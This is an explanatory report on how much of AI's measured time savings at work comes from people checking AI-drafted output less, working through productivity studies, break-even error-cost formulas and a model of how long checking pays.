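# How Much of AI's Measured Time Savings Comes from Less Human Checking

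## What a time saving can consist of

Studies of artificial intelligence (AI) at work usually report a time saving, which is the working time a task takes without AI minus the time it takes with AI, measured until the worker hands over the result. Most of the tools in these studies are generative, meaning they produce text, computer code or images on request. A person may then read the draft line by line, glance at it or send it on without reading it. Managers use the reported savings to decide where to introduce AI, and economists use them in forecasts of national growth.

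Checking, or verification, is human effort spent finding out whether work is correct before anyone uses it. An escaped error is a mistake that remains when the work is handed over. Checking takes time, so a worker who checks less finishes sooner, with or without a better tool. If a task takes ten minutes less, seven of those minutes might come from a machine doing the typing and three from skipped checking, but timing the task would measure only the total.

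### Where the clock stops

Researchers measure AI productivity in four main ways: timed experiments, output per hour, workers' own reports and system logs.

In a timed experiment, participants do a set task with or without the tool, and researchers record how long they take to submit it. Mistakes in the submitted work show up in the results only if the researchers also grade or audit it, which gives them a measure of quality to compare with the times. Otherwise, a wrong answer submitted in five minutes is counted the same as a correct one submitted in five minutes.

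Firms more often count output per hour. In customer service the unit is usually a resolved case, and *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an essay on measuring the time AI saves, cites a 30% gain in resolutions per hour among less-skilled support agents. This measure stops counting time when the agent closes the case. If the customer's problem returns the next day, it looks like a new case unless the firm links the two contacts. Some firms do link them. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, recorded how fast agents responded and whether customers came back within ten minutes, or between ten minutes and three days.

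Surveys rely on workers' estimates of the time they saved. For the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), economists asked people who had used generative AI how many additional hours they would have needed to get the same amount of work done the previous week without it. Users' answers averaged 5.4% of their working hours in November 2024. In the same economists' continuing survey, the saving across all US work hours rose from 1.6% in 2024 to 2.2% by the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Respondents decide for themselves whether "the same amount of work" means equally accurate work, and their answers leave out any time colleagues later spend correcting that work. A reported saving also need not become extra output. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the correlation between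 the two was 0.008.

System logs cover far more tasks than any experiment. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate, for 100,000 chats, how long each task took and how long a professional would have needed alone. The estimates came to about 90 minutes without AI and a saving of about 80%. Anthropic warned that it could not count the time people spent validating the answer after the chat ended. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* that the company later halved its productivity forecast when it took Claude's failures into account.

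METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a similar method on 5,305 transcripts from seven METR technical staff. It counted every ten-minute window in which the person typed a message as working time, so a long stretch of reading code without typing could go uncounted. An AI judge scored a task as successful if the person moved on without complaint, so work with a bug nobody noticed counted as finished. By this measure, people worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast. METR treats the range as a soft upper bound, mainly for two reasons unrelated to checking. People gave the tool jobs they would not otherwise have done, and they were faster at their own specialities than the generic engineer in the comparison.

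### An early experiment with both time and quality

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, *Science*, 2023) measured both how long people took to write and the quality of what they wrote. The study gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers, two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it on the second task. Three experienced people from the same occupation graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

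The control group averaged 27 minutes on the second task. The group with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and its grades were 18% higher.

A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first output unedited. Another 53% said they had edited it, but most of these were active for no more than two minutes after pasting in the text. The editing did not help, since grades were unrelated to the time spent after pasting, and people using ChatGPT scored no higher than its raw output. So for generic prose, skipping the edit does not seem to have lowered quality in a way graders could see. This result does not extend to factual errors, because the tasks did not require precise accuracy, and Noy and Zhang thought that fact-checking open-ended work would exceed their budget for evaluators. In *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, Noy told MIT News that the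 speed gains would be smaller in real jobs, partly because people need time to check facts.

Even this careful design leaves the amount of checking uncertain. In their March 2023 working paper of the same title, Noy and Zhang (2023) put the unedited share at 68%, about double the later figure. Participants also reported spending more than half their time editing with ChatGPT, compared with a quarter without it. Given the average task times, those shares imply more than eight minutes of editing with ChatGPT and roughly seven without it, yet minute-by-minute snapshots of the text showed only about three minutes of activity after pasting. Participants may have counted prompting as editing, overstated their editing time, or spent some of it reading, which doesn't change the text and so wouldn't appear in the snapshots.

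### The parts of a task

People working on a task spend time producing a first version, checking it, fixing the errors they find, and dealing later with the errors they missed. AI can shorten or lengthen each part.

*Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Feigh, 2026) mentions an executive assistant who drafts itineraries with AI and has found enough problems that she now reserves time for checking them. Suppose she is planning a trip to three cities. Looking up the flights and typing the itinerary herself takes an hour. The tool drafts it in a minute, but she may have to explain the traveller's habits three times before the draft is usable. Checking is quick if each line links to its booking. Without links, it can take longer than before, because she used to see every booking as she typed the times and now has to open them all again to check the finished page. She may be able to fix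 a wrong hotel date with one sentence to the tool, but the new draft may introduce an error in the train booking.

The draft can also reduce later trouble or add to it. It may avoid a clash between meetings that a tired person would have overlooked. It may also give a departure in the wrong time zone, so the assistant spends an afternoon rebooking and the traveller loses a day. The traveller's lost day is a shifted cost, meaning harm from an escaped error that falls later or on someone other than the person who saved the time.

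Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model these parts mathematically in *Queue & AI*. An AI draft takes almost no human time to produce. It takes *r* minutes to review and, if an error escapes, a further *R* minutes of rework, meaning correction after the handover. As an invented example, suppose a task always takes one person 25 minutes by hand. With AI it takes 10 minutes of review, but one task in twenty needs another 200 minutes of rework. The average falls to 20 minutes. If tasks arrive at random, one every 50 minutes on average, the model gives an average wait of about 38 minutes before anyone starts on a task, against about 12 without AI, because each long repair delays the tasks behind it. If rework were short enough, AI would reduce both the average time per task and the wait. A firm that tracks only its average time per task can't tell whether AI has made waits longer or shorter.

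### Four ways checking shrinks

The assistant can skim the itinerary for sense without opening the bookings. She can skip the check and forward the draft. Her office can make a rule that removes the check, for instance by having itineraries for one-day domestic trips sent straight from the tool. Or she can leave the check to someone else, such as a colleague, a client or the traveller at the airport.

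A rule that removes a check is on record, and whoever wrote it may have tested the tool first. Skimming is much harder to detect, since the worker opened the draft and can honestly report having reviewed it. When the check passes to a customer, the firm's hours fall, but nobody measures the extra time the customer spends. A heavy workload can cause both skimming and skipping. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, it makes sense for a reviewer with a long queue to let more drafts through unread and spend less time on the ones they read.

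Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same model to write a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it through, notices no errors and finishes in 6. Their measured savings are 56 and 84 minutes. Lijo would call the extra 28 minutes moved time, because someone else now has to find the wrong figures. In this example, a third of the faster analyst's saving comes from not checking the draft against the filings, but a general formula for that share also has to account for mistakes in briefs written by hand.

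### An older problem: supervising automation

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, described the difficulty long before generative AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. Operators monitor poorly when the system has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also cited a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

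Two years later, in *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods examined the expert systems of the time, programs that offered a diagnosis or a recommendation. Their designers left users to enter data and filter out bad answers. Users remained responsible for the outcome but in practice could only accept or reject the program's answer, and Woods feared they would come to always do one or the other. He asked how well people tell a machine's right answers from its wrong ones, and found that very little was known. Users could work out their own answer and compare, but that takes up most of the time the machine was supposed to save.

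The parallel with drafting is imperfect. A plant operator watches a changing display for a rare event, whereas an assistant with an itinerary can see all of it at once and take as long as she likes. Bainbridge's warning about a long run of good performance applies to drafting more readily than does the research she cites on how quickly attention fades.

### Three rival accounts

One explanation is that the savings are real efficiency, because AI produces work faster and the checks that people drop were catching little. Noy and Zhang's grades are consistent with this, to the extent that grades can show it. Lijo adds a small case in which the reviewer was also an AI model. It checked every line of 20 financial briefs written by another model and found nothing to correct, and the two models together took 3.2 times as long as one stronger model working alone.

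A second account is that the savings come partly from leaving work unchecked. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result stays high because feedback on mistakes comes late and experts are scarce. Firms then have an incentive to use work without verifying it and let hidden risks accumulate. The argument is theoretical and does not measure how often firms do this.

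Others say that people do check AI's work, and that checking uses up much of the time saved. Feigh takes this view, though she grants that people don't always check and that the research does not establish a universal "tax". Figures that Lijo takes from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, show how large the burden could be. An expert needed 404 minutes for a task and GPT-5, a 2025 model, needed about 4.5, but the expert took 109 minutes to review a draft. If the expert reviews every draft and redoes the failures, the gain in speed falls from ninetyfold to between 1.12 and 1.39 times, but whether experts do review every draft is disputed.

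Identifying the source of a time saving requires a record of checking time as well as total time, and a blind audit, in which someone who does not know whether the worker used AI inspects the finished work. If the saving is real efficiency, the finished work should contain no more errors than before, even if workers check less. If the saving comes from leaving work unchecked, checking time falls and the auditor finds more errors. If checking uses up most of the time AI saves, checking time holds steady or grows and the total saving is small. All three could be true at once, in different occupations or among workers in the same office.

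## How to separate efficiency from reduced checking

"Time saved by checking less" can mean the minutes people no longer spend on checking, or the minutes of savings they would lose if their work had to contain no more errors than it did before AI. These two figures can differ greatly.

Suppose a second person in an office spends ten minutes reading each standard letter and in several years has never found a mistake. The office starts drafting the letters with AI, which writes them just as accurately, and drops the second reading. The ten minutes saved on each letter come entirely from less checking, yet the office would not need to restore any of that time to keep errors at the old level. Dropping a check that catches nothing is a real efficiency gain, though the office could have done it without AI.

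Suppose a translator spends 15 minutes checking each document, both before and after adopting AI. The AI's mistakes read more smoothly than the translator's own, so the translator catches fewer of them in the same time. Logged checking time would not drop. But if restoring the old accuracy would take 30 minutes of checking, then 15 minutes of the measured saving depend on accepting extra errors.

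To measure the reduction in checking time, researchers have to separate checking from writing, and that division is often arbitrary for work done without AI. A person typing an itinerary by hand, for example, checks each booking while copying it. Holding errors constant avoids this problem because it requires only total times and error counts. It also comes closer to telling employers what they want to know, how much time AI would save if the work stayed as good as before.

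An office that wants to drop a check because it catches nothing needs a long record of error-free drafts. If auditors inspect *n* drafts and find no errors, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI model wrote 140 financial briefs without a mistake, which put its error rate below 2.1% at that confidence level. The experiment's instructions counted a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as 600, so checking saved time only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong, and the check could be dropped. An office that can tolerate only one faulty draft in a thousand would first need to audit about 3,000 drafts without finding an error.

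### Putting a price on the extra errors

Lijo proposes that every study of AI at work report both the time saved and the excess of escaped errors. The excess is the proportion of AI-assisted work in which a blind audit finds an error, minus the same proportion for unaided work. An error is anything the person who ordered the work would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or an invented citation. The excess can be negative, because a tool may catch mistakes that people would have made on their own.

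If AI saves time and adds no errors, the decision to use it is easy. If it saves time and adds errors, someone has to weigh minutes against mistakes. Lijo declines to set a general price, since a wrong figure in a board memo matters more than a wrong colour on a slide, and instead calculates the price at which the decision flips. This is the break-even error cost:

break-even error cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task

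Suppose AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. The break-even repair time is 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes per error. The tool saves time overall if an escaped error takes less than ten hours to fix, counting everyone's time, and loses time if it takes more. A tool that makes work slower but reduces errors saves time overall only when an error takes longer to fix than the break-even figure. Health economists use the same kind of ratio when they divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings.

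Users of the ratio still have to find out how much harm an error does, which is often the hardest number to get. The ratio also doesn't show whether a few more minutes of checking would have removed the errors.

### The share due to less checking

Three task times are enough to calculate how much of a time saving comes from letting more errors through. Let *U* be the time a task takes without AI, *A* the time people actually take with AI, and *E* the time they would take with AI if they checked and corrected the work until it had no more undetected errors than unaided work.

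The measured saving is *U* − *A*. The equal-quality time saving, which is what would remain if people held errors at the old level, is *U* − *E*. Subtracting one from the other leaves *E* − *A*, the minutes that depend on stopping early. Divided by the measured saving, this gives:

share due to less checking = (*E* − *A*) ÷ (*U* − *A*)

For the faster of Lijo's two analysts, *U* is 90 minutes, *A* is 6, and *E* is the 34 minutes that the careful analyst took. The share of the saving that comes from reduced checking is (34 − 6) ÷ (90 − 6) = 28/84, or one third. The other 56 minutes of the saving would remain at equal quality.

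This result assumes the checked brief is exactly as accurate as one written by hand. But people also miscopy figures. If handwritten briefs usually contained one wrong figure, the faster analyst would have to correct only one of the draft's two wrong figures to match them. If that took 20 minutes in all, the share would be 14/84, or one sixth.

The careful analyst spent some of the 28 minutes comparing figures with the filings and the rest correcting the two that were wrong. "Less checking" therefore means both the checking that someone skipped and the corrections it would have led to. The corrections count because an analyst who doesn't find an error spends no time fixing it.

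For a whole office, the formula uses average times. If half the analysts work in 34 minutes and half in 6, the average is 20 minutes and the share is (34 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20), or 20%. Plain averages matter because the effect on the typical task can differ from the effect on total hours. Lijo constructs a case in which AI makes the typical task about 10% slower and still cuts total hours by about 10%, because it saves time on long tasks and adds time to short ones. A worker normally does a given task only once, with AI or without it, so a trial can estimate the share for a group of tasks but not for a single one.

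The share of time savings that comes from less checking is zero when AI-assisted work has the same number of errors as unaided work, even if people have stopped checking altogether. The share is negative when the assisted work has fewer errors, because people could check even less and still make no more errors than in unaided work.

The share can also exceed 100%. Suppose a lawyer needs 60 minutes to summarise a contract by hand and 40 minutes with AI, but the AI-assisted summary misstates several clauses. Finding and correcting enough of these errors to match the handwritten version would bring the total to 75 minutes. The share is then (75 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 175%, and at equal quality AI adds 15 minutes to the task. The formula has no useful meaning if AI saved no time, because the denominator is then zero or negative.

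The share of the saving that comes from less checking equals the time needed to remove one error before handover, divided by the break-even error cost. This is because *E* − *A* is the number of extra errors per task multiplied by that removal time, and *U* − *A* is the same number of errors multiplied by the break-even error cost. If removing an error takes 150 minutes of checking and repair and the break-even error cost is 600 minutes, a quarter of the saving comes from less checking.

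### Consultants with a task GPT-4 handled badly

Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that they had chosen in advance because GPT-4, a 2023 model, did it badly. Lijo uses their results to calculate the break-even error cost. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% reached the correct answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were correct. Those with GPT-4 but no introduction took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% were correct.

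For the group with the introduction, AI saved 11.5 minutes and added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so it broke even if each wrong answer later took 11.5 ÷ 0.245, or about 47 minutes, to catch and undo. For the group without it, the break-even time is about 49 minutes. AI was therefore worth using on this task only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 1.3 times as long as doing the whole task by hand. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that.

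The share is harder to pin down because the published results do not include the time consultants with GPT-4 would have needed to reach 84.5% accuracy, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the consultants knew which answers were wrong without spending any time checking, and redid some of those by hand as quickly and accurately as the group without AI. Each attempt would take 37.7 minutes and succeed 84.5% of the time, so each corrected answer would take about 45 minutes. Dividing that by the break-even time of 47 minutes gives a share of about 95%. The share would probably exceed 100% if the consultants had to find the wrong answers themselves, and would be much lower if knowing that an answer was wrong made it quick to fix.

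The results also don't show why the consultants with AI made more errors. They may have believed GPT-4 erred less often than it did. They may also have thought careful checking wasn't worth the effort in an experiment with little at stake. Lijo notes that researchers could separate these explanations by varying the stakes or by telling participants the model's true error rate.

The result applies to one task, which the researchers chose for its difficulty. On tasks that GPT-4 handled well, consultants in the same study worked 25% faster and scored at least 30% higher on quality. If the quality scores also reflect errors, none of that time saving came from less checking.

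### GDPval and the cost of reviewing every draft

Results from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) put limits on the share of time savings that comes from less checking, although the study did not time people working with AI. It collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and analysed 220 of them in detail. Experts who did the tasks estimated that they took 404 minutes on average. Other experts then compared the models' work with the human versions without knowing which was which, and preferred GPT-5's work 39% of the time.

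Patwardhan and colleagues used the time graders needed when they first graded a task, 109 minutes, as a proxy for review time. But graders were ranking two or more pieces of work, while an office reviewer has one draft and may have to trace each figure to its source.

The paper's basic scenario has an expert ask GPT-5 for a draft, review it, and redo the entire task by hand if the draft falls short. The draft takes 4.5 minutes, the review takes 109, and 61% of drafts lead to a 404-minute redo, so the average time is about 360 minutes, or 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. For GPT-4o, an older model that won only 12.5% of comparisons, the same calculation gives 0.87, so the expert would have been quicker without it, because reviewing bad drafts took more time than the occasional good one saved.

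Lijo objects that a failed draft does not always need a full redo. If every fix were trivial, GPT-5's speed-up would be 404 ÷ 113.5, or 3.56 times. A perfect model with the same drafting speed could not do better, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each draft.

These figures fit the share formula if *A* is the time taken by someone who hands over GPT-5's draft unread. That person takes 4.5 minutes and appears to save 399.5. The table shows how much of this apparent saving disappears when an expert reviews every draft, depending on what the expert does with the bad ones.

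| What the expert does after reviewing a draft | Average time with AI | Speed-up | Share of the unread saving that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes only trivial fixes | 114 minutes | 3.56 times | 27% |
| Redoes by hand only the drafts that are unfit for use | 185 minutes | 2.2 times | 45% |
| Asks GPT-5 again until a draft beats the expert's own work | 291 minutes | 1.39 times | 72% |
| Redoes by hand every draft that loses to the expert's own work | 360 minutes | 1.12 times | 89% |

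The 185-minute estimate draws on a follow-up in which Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to judge a sample of GPT-5's losing drafts. The experts most often rated the drafts acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the estimate assumes that only this share of losing drafts needed redoing. The estimate is probably closer to a comparison at equal quality, in the sense used here, because a report can lack helpful detail without containing an error.

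All four rows assume that the expert's own work is correct and needs no review. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that professionals or their supervisors would commonly review this work too. If that review also took 109 minutes, the unaided time would be 513 minutes, and the speed-ups would range from about 1.2 to 4.5 instead of 1.12 to 3.56. Two other omissions favour AI, because the calculation assumes that reviewers catch every bad draft and leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which occurred in roughly 3% of the losing drafts.

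Later models have higher win rates. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports a rate of 70.9% for GPT-5.2. With the older drafting and review times, that rate raises the basic speed-up from 1.12 to about 1.75. The ceiling of 3.56 would barely change unless reviewing also became faster.

Newer results are harder to use this way. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored about the same on GDPval-AA v2, its own version of the test. The firm rates models from blind comparisons between pairs of outputs, according to its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. These ratings rank the models but don't show how often a draft is as good as an expert's, which the formula requires. OpenAI published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article on the model's test results.

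A high score on GDPval would not by itself show that an office could stop reviewing AI drafts. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GDPval's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike much of what professionals do. More recently, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, so someone still has to review AI drafts for that kind of work.

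### Which studies could measure the share

The consultant study measured *U* and *A* but not *E*, and GDPval's value for *E* depends on assumptions about what reviewers do. Researchers can get a better estimate of *E* in several ways.

Blind audits of work done with and without AI can show whether the AI-assisted work contains extra errors. Combined with data on time spent, they also give the break-even error cost, at which the extra errors cancel out the time saved. They don't show how long it would take to remove those errors. When errors are rare, auditors also have to inspect a lot of work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in faulty work from 2% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, they need about 1,100 pieces from each group.

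If auditors miss the same proportion of errors in both groups, the difference between the groups will look smaller than it is, but this will not create a difference where none exists. If they are better at spotting human errors than AI errors, or the reverse, the measured difference can be too large or too small. Keeping auditors blind to which work used AI can also be difficult. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from files, but graders could still have recognised OpenAI's models by their dashes, Claude by its use of the first person, and Grok because it sometimes mentioned its own name.

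Researchers who seed the work with errors know exactly what there is to find. They can measure how detection improves with effort, then estimate how much more checking it would take to bring errors down to the level found in work done without AI. Lijo ran this kind of test with an AI reviewer that could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It caught none of the seeded errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all with nine, which was enough to cover every line.

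Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and they don't show how often natural ones occur. In Lijo's test, when the reviewer could make at least one lookup, it caught 89% of the errors that replaced one company's figure with another's, compared with 44% to 67% of other kinds, so a different mix of errors would have produced a different detection rate. People who suspect a test may also read more carefully than usual. In a real workplace, researchers have to remove every planted error before the work reaches a client.

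Some work has no single right answer, so researchers can't plant errors in it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, randomised the AI's opinion instead. Fifty data analysts evaluated a policy with the help of an AI agent, and a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour at each step. On the analytical decisions, the analysts went along with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Because both options were defensible, an audit would have found no extra errors even if the analysts had barely weighed the alternatives. However, the method measures only influence, so it can't distinguish an analyst who thought hard and was persuaded from one who didn't think at all.

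Researchers can log checking time to estimate how many of the saved minutes people used to spend checking. Software can record how long a draft stays open and which sources the reader consults, but it can't distinguish careful reading from a window left open. It may also miss time people spend reading without typing, as in METR's study of coding transcripts. Even total time can be hard to log when working habits change. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, found their time measurements unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once. Accurate logs still wouldn't show whether the checking people stopped doing had been catching errors.

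Another approach fixes the quality of the work and measures the time needed to reach it, so people can't appear faster by handing in worse work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, randomly assigned participants to use one of two models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a program for training an AI model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

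The pilot compared one AI model with another, so it does not provide the unaided time needed to calculate the share. The method also controls only for the quality that the score measures. A computer needs only seconds to time a program, but no comparable score exists for a legal memo or a discharge summary. Even in software, a score can miss a lot. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

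Cost pushes researchers towards tasks that are easy to score. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes giving engineers each new model to use on about 50 fixed tasks, preferably ones that are easy to verify, at about $10,000 per model. Skipped checking matters least on such tasks, because a quick test exposes the errors anyway. The post also proposes estimating how long the tasks would take without AI rather than measuring it.

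Requiring checks on a random subset of tasks comes closest to measuring *E* directly. Researchers would randomly divide tasks into three groups. In the first, people work without AI. In the second, they use AI and check as much as they like. In the third, they use AI and must complete a set check, such as comparing every figure with its source. Auditors would then review all the work blind.

Suppose the unaided group takes 60 minutes per task and 4% of its work contains an error. People who use AI as they like take 25 minutes, with errors in 9%. Those with the required check take 37 minutes, with errors in 3%. The check adds 12 minutes per task and removes six errors per hundred tasks, but matching the unaided group requires removing only five. If checking catches errors at a constant rate, that would take 10 minutes, so *E* is about 35 minutes and the share is 10 ÷ 35, or 29%. If the early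 minutes of a check catch the most errors, the true share is somewhat lower.

People can meet such a requirement by ticking boxes without looking, in which case the audit would show few errors removed for the time spent. A required check may also be less efficient than one an experienced worker would choose, which would make *E* too high. If errors stay above the unaided level even with the full check, the study gives only a minimum for the share.

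The unaided group may become the hardest to recruit. Becker and colleagues redesigned their experiment mainly because a growing number of developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. These refusals probably made the measured speed-up too low. Without an unaided group, researchers can still measure how many minutes people save by skipping checks if they compare required checking with ordinary use. But they cannot calculate what share of AI's time savings those minutes make up, and they have no current human error rate to use as the standard.

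## Why people check less when AI does the drafting

Anyone checking a draft has to decide when to stop. Another minute might turn up an error, or it might be wasted because the draft is already correct. In Lijo's mathematical model of this decision, sensible people check less as AI improves. People who overrate the AI also check less, but the results for the finished work are very different.

### How long it pays to check

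The model borrows from search theory, which a US Navy research group worked out in the 1940s. A draft contains an error with probability *q*. If there is an error, the time it takes to find varies at random around an average of *κ* (kappa) minutes. The chance that the checker has found it after *V* minutes is

*s*(*V*) = 1 − exp(−*V*/*κ*)

If *κ* is 5 minutes, a checker finds 18% of errors in the first minute, 63% within five minutes and 95% within fifteen. The checker catches the same proportion of the remaining errors each minute, and so finds fewer as time goes on.

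An error found during the check takes *R* minutes to repair. An error the check misses takes *c* minutes to deal with later, counting everyone's time, and *c* is larger than *R*. Finding an error therefore saves *c* − *R* minutes. The worker in the model knows the error rate and wants to minimize total time, including the time spent later. So the worker keeps checking until another minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute.

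In Lijo's example *κ* is 5, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so each error found saves 590 minutes. Suppose one draft in ten contains an error. The first minute of checking has a 1.8% chance of finding it, which makes that minute worth almost 11 minutes of later trouble. After 12 minutes, only about 0.9% of drafts still contain an error the checker has missed. The next minute has a 0.16% chance of finding it and is worth slightly less than a minute, so it is time to stop. The exact answer is 12.3 minutes, from the formula

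*V*\* = *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*)

In this formula, *V*\* is the best checking time, ln is the natural logarithm and *q*† is a threshold error rate, here 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. If fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, even the first minute of checking takes more time than it saves, and the worker should hand the draft over unread. To show with 95% confidence that an AI is below this threshold, an office would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

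### Better drafts save time but not errors

If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the best checking time in this example falls from 12.3 minutes to 0.8, but 0.85% of the work still goes out with an error. The worker stops checking when the remaining risk reaches the 0.85% threshold, which happens sooner with a cleaner draft. Escaped errors become rarer only when the AI's error rate drops below that threshold. If the AI errs in 0.5% of drafts, the worker doesn't check at all, and 0.5% of the work contains an error.

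Under the previous section's definition, this reduction in checking does not count towards the share of savings due to less checking, because no more errors escape than before. If the model is right, the entire drop in checking time after an office upgrades its AI can be a real gain in efficiency.

An office that wants fewer escaped errors can make drafts easier to check, for instance by linking each figure to its source. Halving *κ* to 2.5 minutes lowers the threshold to 0.42% and cuts the best checking time for drafts with a 10% error rate from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. Doubling the later loss from an error lowers the threshold by about the same amount, but it raises the best checking time for those drafts to nearly 16 minutes.

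### The cost of over-trust

Now suppose the worker over-trusts the AI, believing it errs in 1% of drafts when it actually errs in 10%. The worker checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and also makes fewer repairs, so the work is ready about 12 minutes sooner. But 8.5% of finished tasks now contain an error, up from 0.85%. Each error wastes 600 minutes, so the extra 7.6 errors per hundred tasks add up to about 46 minutes per task. Subtracting the 12 minutes saved leaves a loss of 33.5 minutes per task.

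A study that measured only time to handover would record the 12 minutes as a gain. The opposite mistake causes a much smaller loss. A worker who believes the AI is ten times worse than it is spends 11.5 extra minutes checking, but the extra checking catches some errors, so the net loss is 7 minutes.

### What depends on the assumptions

The constant rate of escaped errors is the least robust result. It assumes that checkers spend the planned time on a draft even after they find an error. If they stop at the first error, the escape rate is 0.84% when 2% of drafts are faulty and 0.60% when 30% are, so slightly more errors escape when the AI is better. The escape rate also changes as the AI improves if the chance of finding an error follows a different curve, for example because errors get easier to spot as the checker learns the document. In that case, a tenfold improvement no longer cuts checking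 time by a fixed number of minutes.

Some checks can also be completed. A person who compares nine figures with nine lines of a company's accounts has nothing left to check, so there may be no errors left. Contracts and computer programs can rarely be checked this completely.

The result for over-trust is more robust because it holds for any shape of the curve. A worker who underestimates the error rate never checks for longer than a well-informed one and never lets fewer errors through. The figure of 33.5 minutes does depend on the curve. The model assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs introduce no new errors, and that checkers waste no time on false alarms.

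### When someone else bears the loss

Lijo's worker counts every later minute as if it were their own, but in most jobs an employer, a colleague or a customer bears much of that burden. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this difference. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and verify the result, or give it to an AI and pass the result on unread. The worker picks whichever option is best for them, and the institution is affected by the result.

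In the paper's main illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a loss of its own. One worker is bad at spotting AI errors and takes 3 units of effort to do the task by hand. Passing on the AI's work unread saves this worker those 3 units and loses 1.4 in expected success. That leaves the worker 1.6 units better off, so the choice is sensible and rests on a correct judgment of the AI. But the institution loses 2.6 units in expected success and gets back only 0.9 from the lower effort, which leaves it 1.7 units worse off.

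A better AI can make this worse. A worker who needs only 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand gains nothing by using unchecked output from an AI that succeeds 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker does gain, but the institution ends up 1 unit worse off than when the worker did everything by hand. Training people to check can backfire for a similar reason. Someone who gets a little better at spotting errors may switch from manual work to AI before they can spot enough of them to match their old results.

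In Huang and colleagues' theoretical model, workers are more likely to verify if the institution pays them for checking it can observe. This depends on whether the institution can recognise careful checking. The paper uses real data only to illustrate how someone might estimate the model's quantities.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that whole firms have the same kind of incentive, because other people bear some of the risk of their unchecked work. The paper suggests that generative AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code because people can check them in seconds. Longer and more specialised jobs take much longer to check, which means a higher *κ* in Lijo's terms. If *κ* rose from 5 minutes to 50, the threshold would rise from 0.85% to 8.5%, and even a well-informed worker who bore all the consequences of errors would let ten times as many through.

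The same paper predicts a shortage of people able to check. Junior staff learn to recognise bad work partly by doing routine tasks, and AI is taking over those tasks. It also warns that using one AI to check another can create false confidence, since both may miss the same errors. It is unclear how quickly checking will fall behind, because automatic tests and linked sources can make it easier too.

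### Telling the causes apart

A log can show that someone spent 30 seconds on a draft, but not why. The person may have correctly judged that the draft needed no more time, may have trusted the AI too much, may have had little to lose from an error, or may have had forty other drafts waiting. The table uses Lijo's figures to show how each cause would affect checking and errors. The AI errs in 10% of drafts in every row except the one for rational skipping.

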